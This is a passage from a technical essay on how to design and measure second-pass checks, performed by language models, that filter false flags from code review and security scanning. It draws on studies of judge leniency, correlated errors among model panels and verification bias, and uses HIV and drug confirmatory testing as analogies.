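A system also has to choose whether to keep or drop flags when a call to the model fails. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter for security alerts that keeps the whole batch of alerts if the model's reply times out or arrives in the wrong format. A system that treats a missing reply as "not confirmed" would drop both true and false flags, and the loss would look like the result of strict checking.

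### A real bug with a convincing excuse

Some real errors come with an obvious reason to dismiss them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one in an Android audio driver. The driver writes to a list with 16 places, and a line just above rejects any count larger than 16, so the warning that the driver could write past the end of the list looks false. But an attacker can supply a huge negative count, which passes the test because it is less than 16 and then becomes 17 when the program copies it into a smaller type of variable. An earlier language-model filter and human reviewers both missed the bug.

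Li, Zhou and colleagues point out that dropping a flag requires more proof than keeping one. The checker can confirm a flag by finding one way to trigger the error, but to reject it, the checker must rule out every way. A model that stops after finding one plausible safeguard has not done this.

They tested several filters on 200 driver warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false. All of these filters used GPT-5.5:

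| | Real bugs dropped (of 40) | False warnings removed (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, a coding agent | 18 | 124 |
| Codex, told to avoid dropping real bugs | 11 | 123 |
| BugLens, a purpose-built filter | 14 | 127 |
| EVIDENT, static analyser decides | 0 | 102 |

With the instruction to be careful, the agent kept seven more real bugs and only one more false warning. Keeping seven more by changing the cutoff would have let through about 26 more false warnings, so the instruction seems to have improved the agent's judgement, perhaps by making it look harder before dropping a warning. Part of the gain could be luck, because there were only 40 real bugs and 39 of them came from one detector.

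In EVIDENT, the researchers' own system, the model builds a small test program around the suspicious code, and the system drops the warning only if a static analyser rules out the error. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the analyser's results but let it make the final decision, it dropped four real bugs that the analyser had flagged. In three of them, it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers.

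### Prompts that ask for too much

Prompts often tell a checker to keep only what it can prove. The software maker PhotoStructure publishes a review prompt that bars any finding the model hasn't proven "with concrete evidence from the codebase". This rule should prevent a lot of speculation. But however well the checker reasons, it will also drop real errors that depend on things outside the codebase, such as the timing of two processes or the reply from another company's server.

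Requiring proof works well when real errors can usually be proved. To test a suspected SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) asks an agent for two web requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and one that makes it pause for five. A separate program sends both requests and measures the difference. This gives the check new evidence, which can help it separate real flaws from false alarms. Dolan-Gavitt also notes that designing such a test involves a tradeoff between false positives and missed vulnerabilities. For example, if the test system has no database connected, every real injection flaw will fail the test.

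Another common mistake is to confuse whether an error is real with whether it is important. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 may report less if a review prompt tells it to be conservative or to report only severe problems, because it may take the instruction literally. Anthropic recommends asking for everything and filtering in a separate pass. But the same confusion can occur in that pass if its prompt asks whether a flag is "worth reporting". A minor but real error then gets the same verdict as an invented one, and the team can no longer measure r1. Li, Zhou and colleagues avoided this by switching off the part of BugLens that considers security impact, because their labels recorded only whether the error could happen.

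The form of the question can also move the cutoff. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a yes-or-no version of the prompt made three models say "no" more often than a neutral version did, both when "no" was right and when it was wrong. In a second check, a model that leans towards "no" would drop more flags if asked "Is this a real error?" and keep more if asked "Is this a false alarm?" A team could ask both questions about the same flags and count the verdicts that change.

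### Earlier turns in the same session

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested whether earlier work in a session affects a checker's later verdicts. Three open-weight models judged step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Before some judgements, the session contained an exchange in which the model had checked and then repaired a solution to a different problem. In a control condition, it contained an exchange of similar length on a task unrelated to checking. The text of the new task was identical in every condition.

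Across all 15 combinations of model and wording (the researchers used five wordings of the request), the earlier check and repair made the models report fewer errors in correct solutions, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control. To find out whether the models had become more accurate or just more reluctant to report errors, they also ran 929 incorrect solutions and calculated d′ and c, this time comparing with sessions that had no earlier exchange.

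The cutoff moved towards reporting fewer errors in all 15 combinations, and in 13 the change remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Discrimination (d′) did not change significantly in any combination. It may still have changed, because the test for d′ was only half as sensitive as the test for the cutoff, and most of the estimates were slightly positive. When two of the models could reason at length, the cutoff still moved and the estimated change in d′ was almost exactly zero.

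The cost in missed errors was small. With the main wording and the model's own earlier work in the session, these were the changes:

| | Fall in false alarms (percentage points) | Fall in real errors detected (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 6.5 | 1.2 |

The shift probably helped in this case. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms from sessions with no earlier exchange and judged 41 of them plainly wrong. But the same shift could do harm where missed errors matter more or where the model raises fewer false alarms to begin with.

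The models in the experiment checked whole solutions, not flags, so the results may not fully apply to a second check. Mazaheri and Mazaheri call the models more lenient because they let more work pass. A second check that became lenient towards the code in this way would drop more flags. This might happen if a coding agent checks and fixes one flag after another in a single session. Not every model becomes more lenient. The researchers excluded two Gemma models that barely responded to changes in instructions, and one of these raised slightly more false alarms after the earlier exchange. Checking each flag in a fresh context removes the problem.

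### Judges that accept nearly everything

The opposite failure is a check that removes almost nothing. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (*Beyond Consensus*, 2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each piece of feedback, also written by a language model, pointed to a line and explained what was wrong with it, so judging it was much like a second check of a flag. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models.

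Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid items (r1 > 0.96) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones (r0 > 0.75). Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid items, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the fewest. Its d′ was about 1.07, almost the same as for a judge with keep rates of exactly 0.96 and 0.75, so although Gemini was stricter, there is little sign that it was better at recognising bad feedback.

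This leniency is easy to miss because about 92.5% of the feedback was valid, so a judge that accepted everything would be right that often. Accepting everything may even be the right policy for such a list. Out of 1,000 items, the judge that keeps 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones would remove about 19 invalid items and 37 valid ones. Gemini would remove about 40 invalid items and 150 valid ones. Neither check is worthwhile unless bad feedback does considerably more harm than missing feedback.

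Combining judges helped only a little. Jain and colleagues got their best voting result by rejecting an item if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid items, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote. The 14 judges unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the invalid items, and no voting rule can catch those.

The judges also failed to give a usable verdict about 9.7% of the time, often because they garbled the text or line number of the feedback they were judging. A system that treated those cases as rejections could lose roughly a tenth of its true flags through formatting errors alone.

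### Warning signs

The most useful number to watch alongside precision is confirmed errors per 1,000 items checked. In the first table of this section, the strict cutoff and the better checker both have a precision of 70%, but the strict cutoff keeps 24 real errors per 1,000 functions and the better checker keeps 38. If precision rises and confirmed errors per item fall, the check has probably become stricter. The code may also have improved, so it is best to compare the old and new versions of the check on the same flags.

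Drop rates should also be broken down by type of error. On Xiong and Zhang's benchmark, the second check lost 22% of real errors overall, but about 1% for SQL injection and 85% for weak hashing. A high drop rate for one type doesn't prove that the check is losing real errors, because the first pass may raise more false flags of that type. But if the check drops nearly every flag about cryptography, someone should read a sample of them.

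The checker's reasons for dropping flags are also worth reading. A person can check a reason like "The count can never exceed 16 because of the test on line 10" against the code, and in the audio driver it would turn out to be wrong. "There is no evidence that an attacker could reach this" may only mean that the checker didn't find the evidence or couldn't look for it. "This is a best-practice issue" is about the error's importance and leaves open whether it is real. If many dropped flags have reasons like the last two, the team can send those flags back with more context or keep them at the bottom of the list.

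## Choosing a second check that fails differently

Laboratories that test for HIV or drugs have a rule that a confirmatory test should not share the first test's causes of false positives. HIV tests detect antibodies to the virus, but other antibodies in a healthy person's blood can also trigger them. If two tests react to the same unrelated antibody, both will give that person a false positive. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) therefore advises countries to measure how many false positives the candidate tests share, and to combine the tests that share the fewest.

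Drug testing works the same way. The quick urine test uses antibodies that bind to drugs but sometimes also to antibiotics or anti-inflammatory medicines. Treglia, Pallocci and colleagues (2022), in *Policies and Toxicological Screenings for No Drug Addiction*, report 61,008 such tests on an Italian airline's workers, of which 614 were positive. Laboratories rechecked the positive samples with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass and so can distinguish an amphetamine from an antibiotic that binds to the same antibody. They confirmed 424. The other 190, or 31% of the positives, were false.

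A US Labor Department glossary entry, *Confirmatory Test*, requires a different technique and chemical principle from the first test. Under federal drug-testing rules in the Federal Register (2023), if a colour test suggests that someone added chromium to a urine sample and the laboratory only repeats that test, it must report the sample as "invalid". To report it as "adulterated", the laboratory needs a positive result from a different method.

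A second test also has to be accurate by itself. *High level of HIV false positives using EIA-based algorithm in survey* (Augusto, Iriemenam and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey in Mozambique in which two similar antibody tests agreed on 2,518 positives. A more specific kind of test found 792 of these to be negative. The published counts imply that the second antibody test had kept about two thirds of the first one's false positives. But it also reacted to 256 of the 438 samples that the first test had called negative. Most of the overlap therefore probably arose because the second test often gave false positives, and only some of it because the two tests were alike. Augusto and colleagues partly blame poor laboratory practice.

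When a language model rechecks a flag in the same session, the second check shares the first check's conversation, reasoning and model. Each option below removes more of that overlap than the one before, and the last is a test that doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

### The same session or a fresh one

An experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* compared several of these options on the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Reviewers looked for errors in 900 sessions, 90 for each of ten set-ups, and a program matched their findings to the planted errors by line number and keywords. These are six of the set-ups:

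| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, repeat review in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

A review in a fresh session was not significantly better than a single review in the same session. The comparison also changed two things at once, because only the same-session reviewer could see the original request. The only set-up that differed significantly from the fresh session was a repeat review in the same session, which was worse.

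An earlier report on the same data had found a clear advantage for fresh sessions (p = 0.008), but only from the first of three runs. Fresh-session reviews found 56 errors in that run, and 37 and 29 in the other two. *Refute-or-Promote* cites the earlier result in support of its own design.

A fresh session is still a sensible default. It requires little more than rereading the code, and it prevents the shift in the cutoff that Mazaheri and Mazaheri measured after earlier checks in a session. The main risk is that the new session lacks information the old one had, such as a file the first pass opened. A team can avoid this by including the relevant code with the flag.

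### Hiding the reasoning and asking for a refutation

A fresh session may still include the first pass's argument for the flag. A team can give the checker only the claim, such as "this function can write past the end of the list", to keep a persuasive but wrong argument from biasing the second check. Hiding the argument doesn't remove the model's own misunderstandings. The medical-image models in the earlier section mostly repeated their mistakes when they answered again without their first answer in view. Hiding the argument also isn't always necessary, since GPT-4o removed most of its false labels on the Apache emails with its earlier reasons in view.

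A team can also tell the checker to look for reasons why the flag is false. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a project that combined this instruction with hidden reasoning. Over 31 days, Abhinav Agarwal used AI agents to hunt for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. In its final form, the process for security flaws had four stages:

1. One agent argues that the suspected flaw is real. Two others see only the claim and try to refute it from the code.
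2. If the claim survives, two agents argue for it and three against, with different amounts of background information.
3. Agents try to trigger the flaw by running code.
4. A model from another company reviews a short summary.

The process rejected about 135 of 171 candidates, or 79%. Two later campaigns used the finished process, which rejected 25 of 30 candidates. The project led to four entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVEs), one of them still under embargo, and to eight other security-related fixes that the software's maintainers accepted. It cost about $250 in subscription fees, not counting Agarwal's time.

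The rejection rate alone doesn't show that the process was good at telling real flaws from false ones. The accepted reports are better evidence, but nobody measured how many of the rejected candidates were real flaws.

The reviewers rejected at least one real bug. It was in lcms2, a colour-management library, where a calculation could overflow, producing a result too large for the space reserved for it. The reviewers unanimously rejected it because they believed an attack would need a file of at least 174 MB, with no plausible way to deliver it. Agarwal overrode them. An agent given a different task, to search for other ways to trigger the overflow, then found one that needed only 4.8 KB, and the bug became one of the four CVEs.

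The reviewers had objected that the bug was impractical to exploit, not that it didn't exist, so a prompt that asks a model to disprove flags should specify which kind of objection is enough to dismiss a flag.

It isn't clear how much the instruction to disprove contributed, because one person ran the project, changed the process along the way and never tested it with individual parts removed. The choice of target also mattered. About 15 agents found two CVEs in the file-system library libfuse, while more than 80 found none in Chrome. The instruction may simply have made the checkers stricter. A team can test this by comparing d′ with and without the instruction.

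Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a similar check. Cloudflare used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to search more than fifty of its own code repositories, with a first pass deliberately set to report too much. Another agent, with a different prompt and a different model, then reread the code and tried to disprove each finding. It couldn't report findings of its own, because those would not have gone through a second check.

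Cloudflare reports that this works much better than telling one agent to be careful, but publishes no figures. It changed the prompt, the model and the task together, so we can't tell which change helped.

### A different model

The experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* also counted how many planted errors at least one of two fresh-session reviews found:

| The two reviewers | Planted errors found |
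|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The last row leaves out one item because a GPT-5.4 session failed. The mixed pair found 82 of the remaining 145 errors (56.6%). The mixed pair was significantly better than two Claude reviews, but its 4-point lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2 to 10 points).

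The result therefore doesn't show that variety caused the improvement. Replacing both Claude reviews with GPT-5.4 accounts for roughly 10 of the 14 points, and GPT-5.4 may simply be better at this task. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a different model from the one that wrote the material, but it did no better than Claude in a fresh session. Because Claude wrote all the material, the experiment can't separate the effect of a reviewer's independence from that of its ability. Doing so would require several models to each write material and review both their own work and the others'.

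Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors, but their results were not independent. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, compared with about 24 expected by chance.

The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair. In the run used for the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, but the matching program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. The program also counted any real but unplanted defect as a false positive, so the precision figures may be too low.

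In these results, the pairs looked for errors under the OR rule, which counts a flag from either reviewer, so differences between the reviewers lengthened the list of errors found. A second check filters flags under the AND rule, which requires both reviewers to agree, so such differences can remove real errors. If a flag had counted only when both Claude and GPT-5.4 raised it independently, just 35 of the 150 errors would have remained. A real second check should lose fewer, because the flag tells the checker where to look and what to look for. But no model in the experiment judged another model's flags, so the experiment supports adding a different model to the first pass more directly than using one as a filter.

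Other evidence also supports using a different model as a filter. In the medical-image study, models were far more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. In Agarwal's project, a model from another company rejected about five candidates that had survived the earlier stages. It also found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that agents from the first model's family had approved. These numbers are small, but several rounds of checking within one family had missed these problems.

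An outside model also has gaps in its knowledge. *When Does a Second Model Help?* used a keyword search to attribute 187 of the 1,995 false positives from outside models to such gaps. In 136 of these, the reviewer had claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. If the first pass makes that kind of claim about a newly released library, a checker with older training data may well agree, so the checker should be able to look up the documentation.

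The best reviewer may depend on the material. In fresh sessions without the original request, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (an F1 of 40.7% versus 29.8%) but lower on tutorials (24.5% versus 40.7%). Nobody tested whether these differences could be due to chance. A team considering an outside model should first try it on the team's own flags.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A team can ask several models to vote on each flag, but the votes provide less information if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose there are k models. Score each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let the scores have variance σ² and an average correlation of φ between any two models. The variance of the average score is

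Var(average) = (σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With m independent models, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of k models counts as k votes when φ is 0 and as one vote when φ is 1. For values in between, adding models raises the effective number of votes toward 1/φ but never above it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven companies. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Even a very large panel with that correlation would be worth less than 2.6.

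The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Models from different companies were nearly as correlated (0.389) as models from the same company (about 0.436).

People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared errors may not be real errors. This ambiguity doesn't explain most of the effect, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the correlation, and asking every model to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

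Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Their main panel used five small open-weight models with two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs of responses, these ten judges were worth about 3.5 votes. The two prompt styles didn't make the panel more varied, because judges with different styles were on average just as correlated as judges with the same one. On 400 pairs, Hossain and colleagues compared this panel with leading models:

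| Panel | Average correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All six leading models and the five open-weight ones | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The accuracy figures count ties as wrong, which lowers the first row in particular. The most accurate panel had the fewest effective votes. GPT, Claude and Grok rarely made mistakes, but often made them on the same items. Adding weaker models brought in different errors, but also more of them. On a second dataset, on response safety, the panel of eleven had both more effective votes and higher accuracy than the three leading models (71.3% versus 68.0%). A team therefore has to measure accuracy as well as correlation.

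The average correlation between judges' votes can fall while the panel's decisions get worse, because an average can hide a group of judges that all fail on the same kind of item. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answer for up to 20% of one dataset. They chose pairs on which judges with a strong position bias (favouring a response because of its place in the prompt) had backed the losing response. The correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel seemed to be worth 6.0 votes instead of 3.4, but more of its majority decisions were wrong.

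Neither study measured the correlation among the first pass's false flags, which matters most for a second check. The effective number describes the average of the votes, so it doesn't directly give the precision of a list after a majority or unanimous vote.

The rule for combining the votes matters too. When one HIV test is positive and the next is negative, some clinics used a third test as a tiebreaker. WHO advises against this because it increases false positives. In one study, 123 of 129 false diagnoses came from a tiebreaker. The invented code reviewer with 40 true and 95 false flags shows why. Suppose each checker independently keeps 90% of true flags and 10% of false ones:

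| Rule | True flags left | False flags left |
|---|---|---|
| One second check decides | 36 | 9.5 |
| A third check can rescue a rejected flag | 39.6 | 18 |
| Both checks must keep the flag | 32.4 | 0.95 |

The tiebreaker nearly doubles the false flags because it gives each one another chance to be kept. This may be worthwhile when missed errors are very harmful. The three rules would differ less if the checkers tended to make the same mistakes.

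### Running a test

Agarwal's project also shows how a test can overturn a finding that every reviewer accepted. Agents reported a "padding oracle" in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. This flaw lets attackers decrypt a message by sending altered versions and comparing the program's responses. More than 80 agents worked on that campaign, and all ten dedicated reviewers confirmed the flaw. Then a fresh session compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing from them.

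The agents all assumed that an altered message with valid padding (filler that brings a message to the required length) would give the program the real key. Such a message gives it a wrong key, which fails a later check and looks the same from outside as invalid padding. Another opinion based on the same assumption would not have revealed this. After the incident, Agarwal required a test before reporting any security flaw.

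This test was convincing because it measured a specific difference that should appear if the claim were true. A failed attempt to trigger a bug is usually weaker evidence than a successful one. Cloudflare lets its agents write code to trigger a suspected bug, run it, and revise it if it fails. As a result, many findings come with a working demonstration.

A successful test can also mislead. While checking wolfSSL, another encryption library, one of Agarwal's agents wrote a program to detect a leak of secret data. The program instead detected its own calculation of a secret number, so it confirmed a leak it had not observed in the library.

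A test can also repeat the first pass's misunderstanding. Three agents working on wolfSSL read the same specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong. If one of them had written a test from that reading, the test would have checked for the wrong order and reported an error in correct code. A more capable agent in a fresh context caught the mistake, but its greater ability may have helped as much as the fresh context did.

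Laboratories use controls to guard against faulty tests. For certain urine adulterants, Federal Register rules require each batch of confirmatory tests to include one sample known to contain the adulterant and one known not to. A programmer can do the same by running the test on two versions of the code, one with the suspected flaw repaired and one with such a flaw deliberately added. The test should report a flaw only in the second. The wolfSSL program would have failed the control on the repaired version, because it would have reported a leak even when there was none.

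Tests take more work than another model call. Someone has to build the software, set up any database or device it needs, and run possibly dangerous code where it can't do harm. But only flags that remain after the easier checks need testing. WHO cites a model of 100,000 people tested for HIV, 1% of them infected. Requiring three positive results instead of two cut false diagnoses from about 47 to 1 but raised the total cost by less than 1%, because few people needed the third test. It also raised missed infections from 10 to 12.

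### When there is nothing to run

Some errors can't be confirmed by a test. The C++ standard is a document, so nobody can run it to find out whether a sentence is wrong. For this part of the project, Agarwal submitted 587 test programs to several compilers (programs that turn C++ code into something a computer can run) and looked for disagreements. When two compilers treat the same code differently, at least one may be wrong, or the standard may be unclear, so someone has to compare their behaviour with the text. Agreement between compilers is weaker evidence, because separately written programs can share a misreading, as Knight and Leveson found.

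A second check can also look for a source that the first pass didn't read. Several agents from one model family confirmed a supposed defect in the C++ standard that was actually a deliberate decision, recorded only in a list of changes between versions of a proposal. Rereading the standard would not have helped, but someone with access to its history could have settled the question quickly. For a report, the equivalent might be the spreadsheet behind a figure or the full text of a cited paper. Sometimes only the people responsible for the document can decide, and Agarwal used acceptance by the C++ committee as the final confirmation.

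If no such source exists, the second check should allow a third answer besides "real" and "false". HIV programmes can record a result as inconclusive and repeat the whole testing sequence after 14 days. A code reviewer can likewise mark a flag as unresolved and state what information would settle it.

### Matching the check to the false flags

To choose between these options, a team can recheck a sample of false flags with the same model and with others. This shows whether the mistakes are random, specific to one model, or common to several.

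| Second check | What changes | Evidence | Cost or risk | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | Nothing except another look | A repeat review did worse than a fresh one | Cheap, but earlier turns can shift the cutoff | Only when a new session is impractical |
| Fresh session | The checker doesn't see the earlier conversation | No significant gain over the same session | It may lose useful context | As the default, especially for random slips |
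| Hidden reasoning | The checker sees the claim but not the argument for it | Little direct evidence, and models often repeat the mistake | The checker may have to rediscover useful facts | When persuasive explanations often turn out to be wrong |
| Instruction to disprove | The checker looks for reasons to reject the flag | Promising field reports, but no controlled comparison | It may drop real errors | When false flags are common and someone samples the rejected ones |
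| Different model | The checker has different weaknesses | Models accept fewer of one another's errors than of their own, but ability also matters | A weaker model may do worse, and the code may go to another company | When one model keeps making the same mistake |
| Several models | No single model decides | Nine models were worth about two votes | Each extra model adds less information | For ranking flags, after measuring accuracy and shared errors |
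| Running a test | The program's behaviour decides | One test refuted a flaw that ten reviewers had confirmed | Set-up takes work, and a faulty test can mislead | For serious flags that predict something observable |

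## Measuring a second check without fooling yourself

To calculate r1, a team needs to know how many real errors the second check dropped. Many systems delete dropped flags or never show them to anyone, so the team never sees the evidence against its own check. A fair measurement takes five steps:

1. Save every flag before the second check runs, and later add the check's verdict and its reason.
2. Draw random samples of kept and dropped flags, shuffle them together, and have someone label each flag true or false without seeing the verdict.
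3. Scale the results up to the full lists, then calculate r1 and r0 with an interval for each.
4. Search a random sample of the items that the first pass didn't flag, to estimate how many errors the whole system misses.
5. Repeat the measurement when the model or the prompt changes.

The reference label is the verdict from step 2, which the team treats as the truth. It should rest on better evidence than the check had, such as a test run or the opinion of someone who knows the project. The labeller shouldn't see the check's verdict, because someone who knows the check dropped a flag may not look very hard for the error.

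A test can easily reveal its answers by accident. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested a model that scores review comments. The test mixed real comments with altered, false ones. In the first version, the item IDs and the alternating order revealed which comments were false, so Kwon threw it out and started again.

A team's labeller won't be able to settle some flags, and leaving them out can distort the result. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) suggests calculating accuracy twice when a medical test gives unclear results, first counting them all as positive, then all as negative. A team can do the same with these flags.

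### How many dropped flags to label

Suppose the first pass raises 650 flags and the second check keeps 150. The team labels all 150 and finds that 100 are real errors. It then labels 50 of the 500 dropped flags, chosen at random, and finds no real errors, as happened in the agent-skills study's audit of discarded warnings. Finding none in a sample of 50 does not establish that r1 is 100%.

But if 5.8% of the dropped flags were real errors, a random sample of 50 would still contain none of them about one time in 20. So finding none in the sample doesn't rule out 29 real errors among the 500 dropped flags (the one-sided 95% limit). With 29 lost errors, r1 would be 100/129, or about 78%.

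When a sample of n dropped flags contains no real errors, the limit is

highest plausible share of real errors = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. Larger samples give these results for the same 500 dropped flags:

| Dropped flags labelled, none of them real | Highest plausible share of real errors | Real errors that could be among the 500 | Lowest plausible r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 29 | 78% |
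| 100 | 3.0% | 15 | 87% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 7 | 93% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |

The formula is a little too cautious when the sample is a large part of the list, because the labelled flags are no longer uncertain.

If one of the 50 sampled flags were a real error, the best estimate would be 10 lost errors and an r1 of 91%, but r1 could be as low as 69%. The number of dropped flags also matters. If the check had dropped 5,000 flags instead of 500, there could be up to about 290 lost errors even if the sample of 50 contained none, and r1 could be as low as 26%.

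r0 is much easier to measure. In the original example it is 9.1% if the dropped flags include no real errors and 9.6% if they include 29. So a team can know quite precisely how many false flags its check removes while having little idea how many real errors it loses.

If losing a security flaw would be especially harmful, the team can label a larger share of the dropped security flags. It must then estimate the lost errors in each group separately and add up the estimates.

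Finding errors in unflagged items is harder still, because they are rare there and the labeller has no flags to guide the search. The invented reviewer that flagged 135 of 1,000 functions left 10 errors in the other 865. A random sample of 100 of those would contain about one error on average, and often none. Even if the sample contained none, the first pass could have missed as many as about 26 errors, so its recall could be anywhere from 61% to 100%. A team can also plant known errors and count how many the system reports, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

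### Labelling only what the check kept

Medical researchers have long known that they can overlook a test's misses when they mostly verify positive results. Doctors seldom take a biopsy from a patient whose scan looks normal, so a study based on biopsies includes few of the cancers that the scan missed. Researchers call this verification bias, or partial verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

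| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors took biopsies from only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so the 5 cancers the scan missed represent about 50 among all patients with normal scans. The 50 cancers it found represent about 67 among all patients with abnormal scans. The scan's sensitivity is therefore about 67/117, or 57%. Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983.

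The same numbers could describe a second check of 500 flags, with the abnormal scans as kept flags and the normal scans as dropped ones. The correction would then lower r1 from 91% to 57% and r0 from 42% to 9%. Without it, the check would look lenient and seem to lose few real errors, when it is strict and loses almost half of them.

The correction can't make up for a tiny sample. With one cancer among the 40 biopsies instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found this weakness in a published study of a cervical cancer test. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but the figure would have been 70% if one examined woman with a negative test had turned out to have the disease.

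The correction also assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. If developers investigate only the dropped flags that look suspicious, they will find real errors more often than they would in a random sample, and scaling up their results will overstate how many real errors the check loses.

Software companies often publish figures that cover only the flags their second check kept. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, but they see only findings that survived the verification step. The rate could be just as low if that step had thrown away half of the real errors. It may also understate how many of the surviving findings are false, since an engineer who ignores a false finding may not bother to mark it.

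### A large sample that isn't random

Anthropic's search for security flaws in open-source software shows a related problem on a much larger scale. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview looks for flaws and writes reports. A final agent, running on the same model, then has to confirm whether each report is "real and interesting".

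Carlini and colleagues don't give a count of rejected reports. Even that count wouldn't give r1 unless someone also labelled the rejected reports, because the question also removes bugs that are real but minor.

The published figures cover a later stage, in which outside security firms review the candidates. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates by May 22, 2026, and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%) of those they reviewed.

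With 1,900 reviews, the margin of error from chance alone is only about 1.3 percentage points. But Echo, the security company that compiled the figures, pointed out that the firms probably didn't receive a random selection. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that they send the most severe bugs to human reviewers. The FDA stresses that a larger sample doesn't remove this kind of bias. If we assume nothing about the 21,119 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed, the share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 7.5% to 99%.

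By November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidates, 6,376 outside reviews and 6,009 confirmed flaws, or 94.2% of those reviewed. The count now includes other Claude models, and the program still gives priority to severe findings, so the rise from 90.8% could come from better models, a different selection of candidates, or both. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix. Including them makes sense when judging whether flags are true, but it makes 94.2% a poor guide to how many flags are new and useful.

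Some evidence suggests that an early sample was misleading. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports. They calculated that if this rate held for the remaining reports, they would have over a thousand more critical flaws.

Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 of those (69%) as high or critical, so the reviewers' and the model's severity ratings can't have matched exactly on more than 69% of the real findings. Either the first 198 reports weren't typical or the later reviewers applied a stricter standard.

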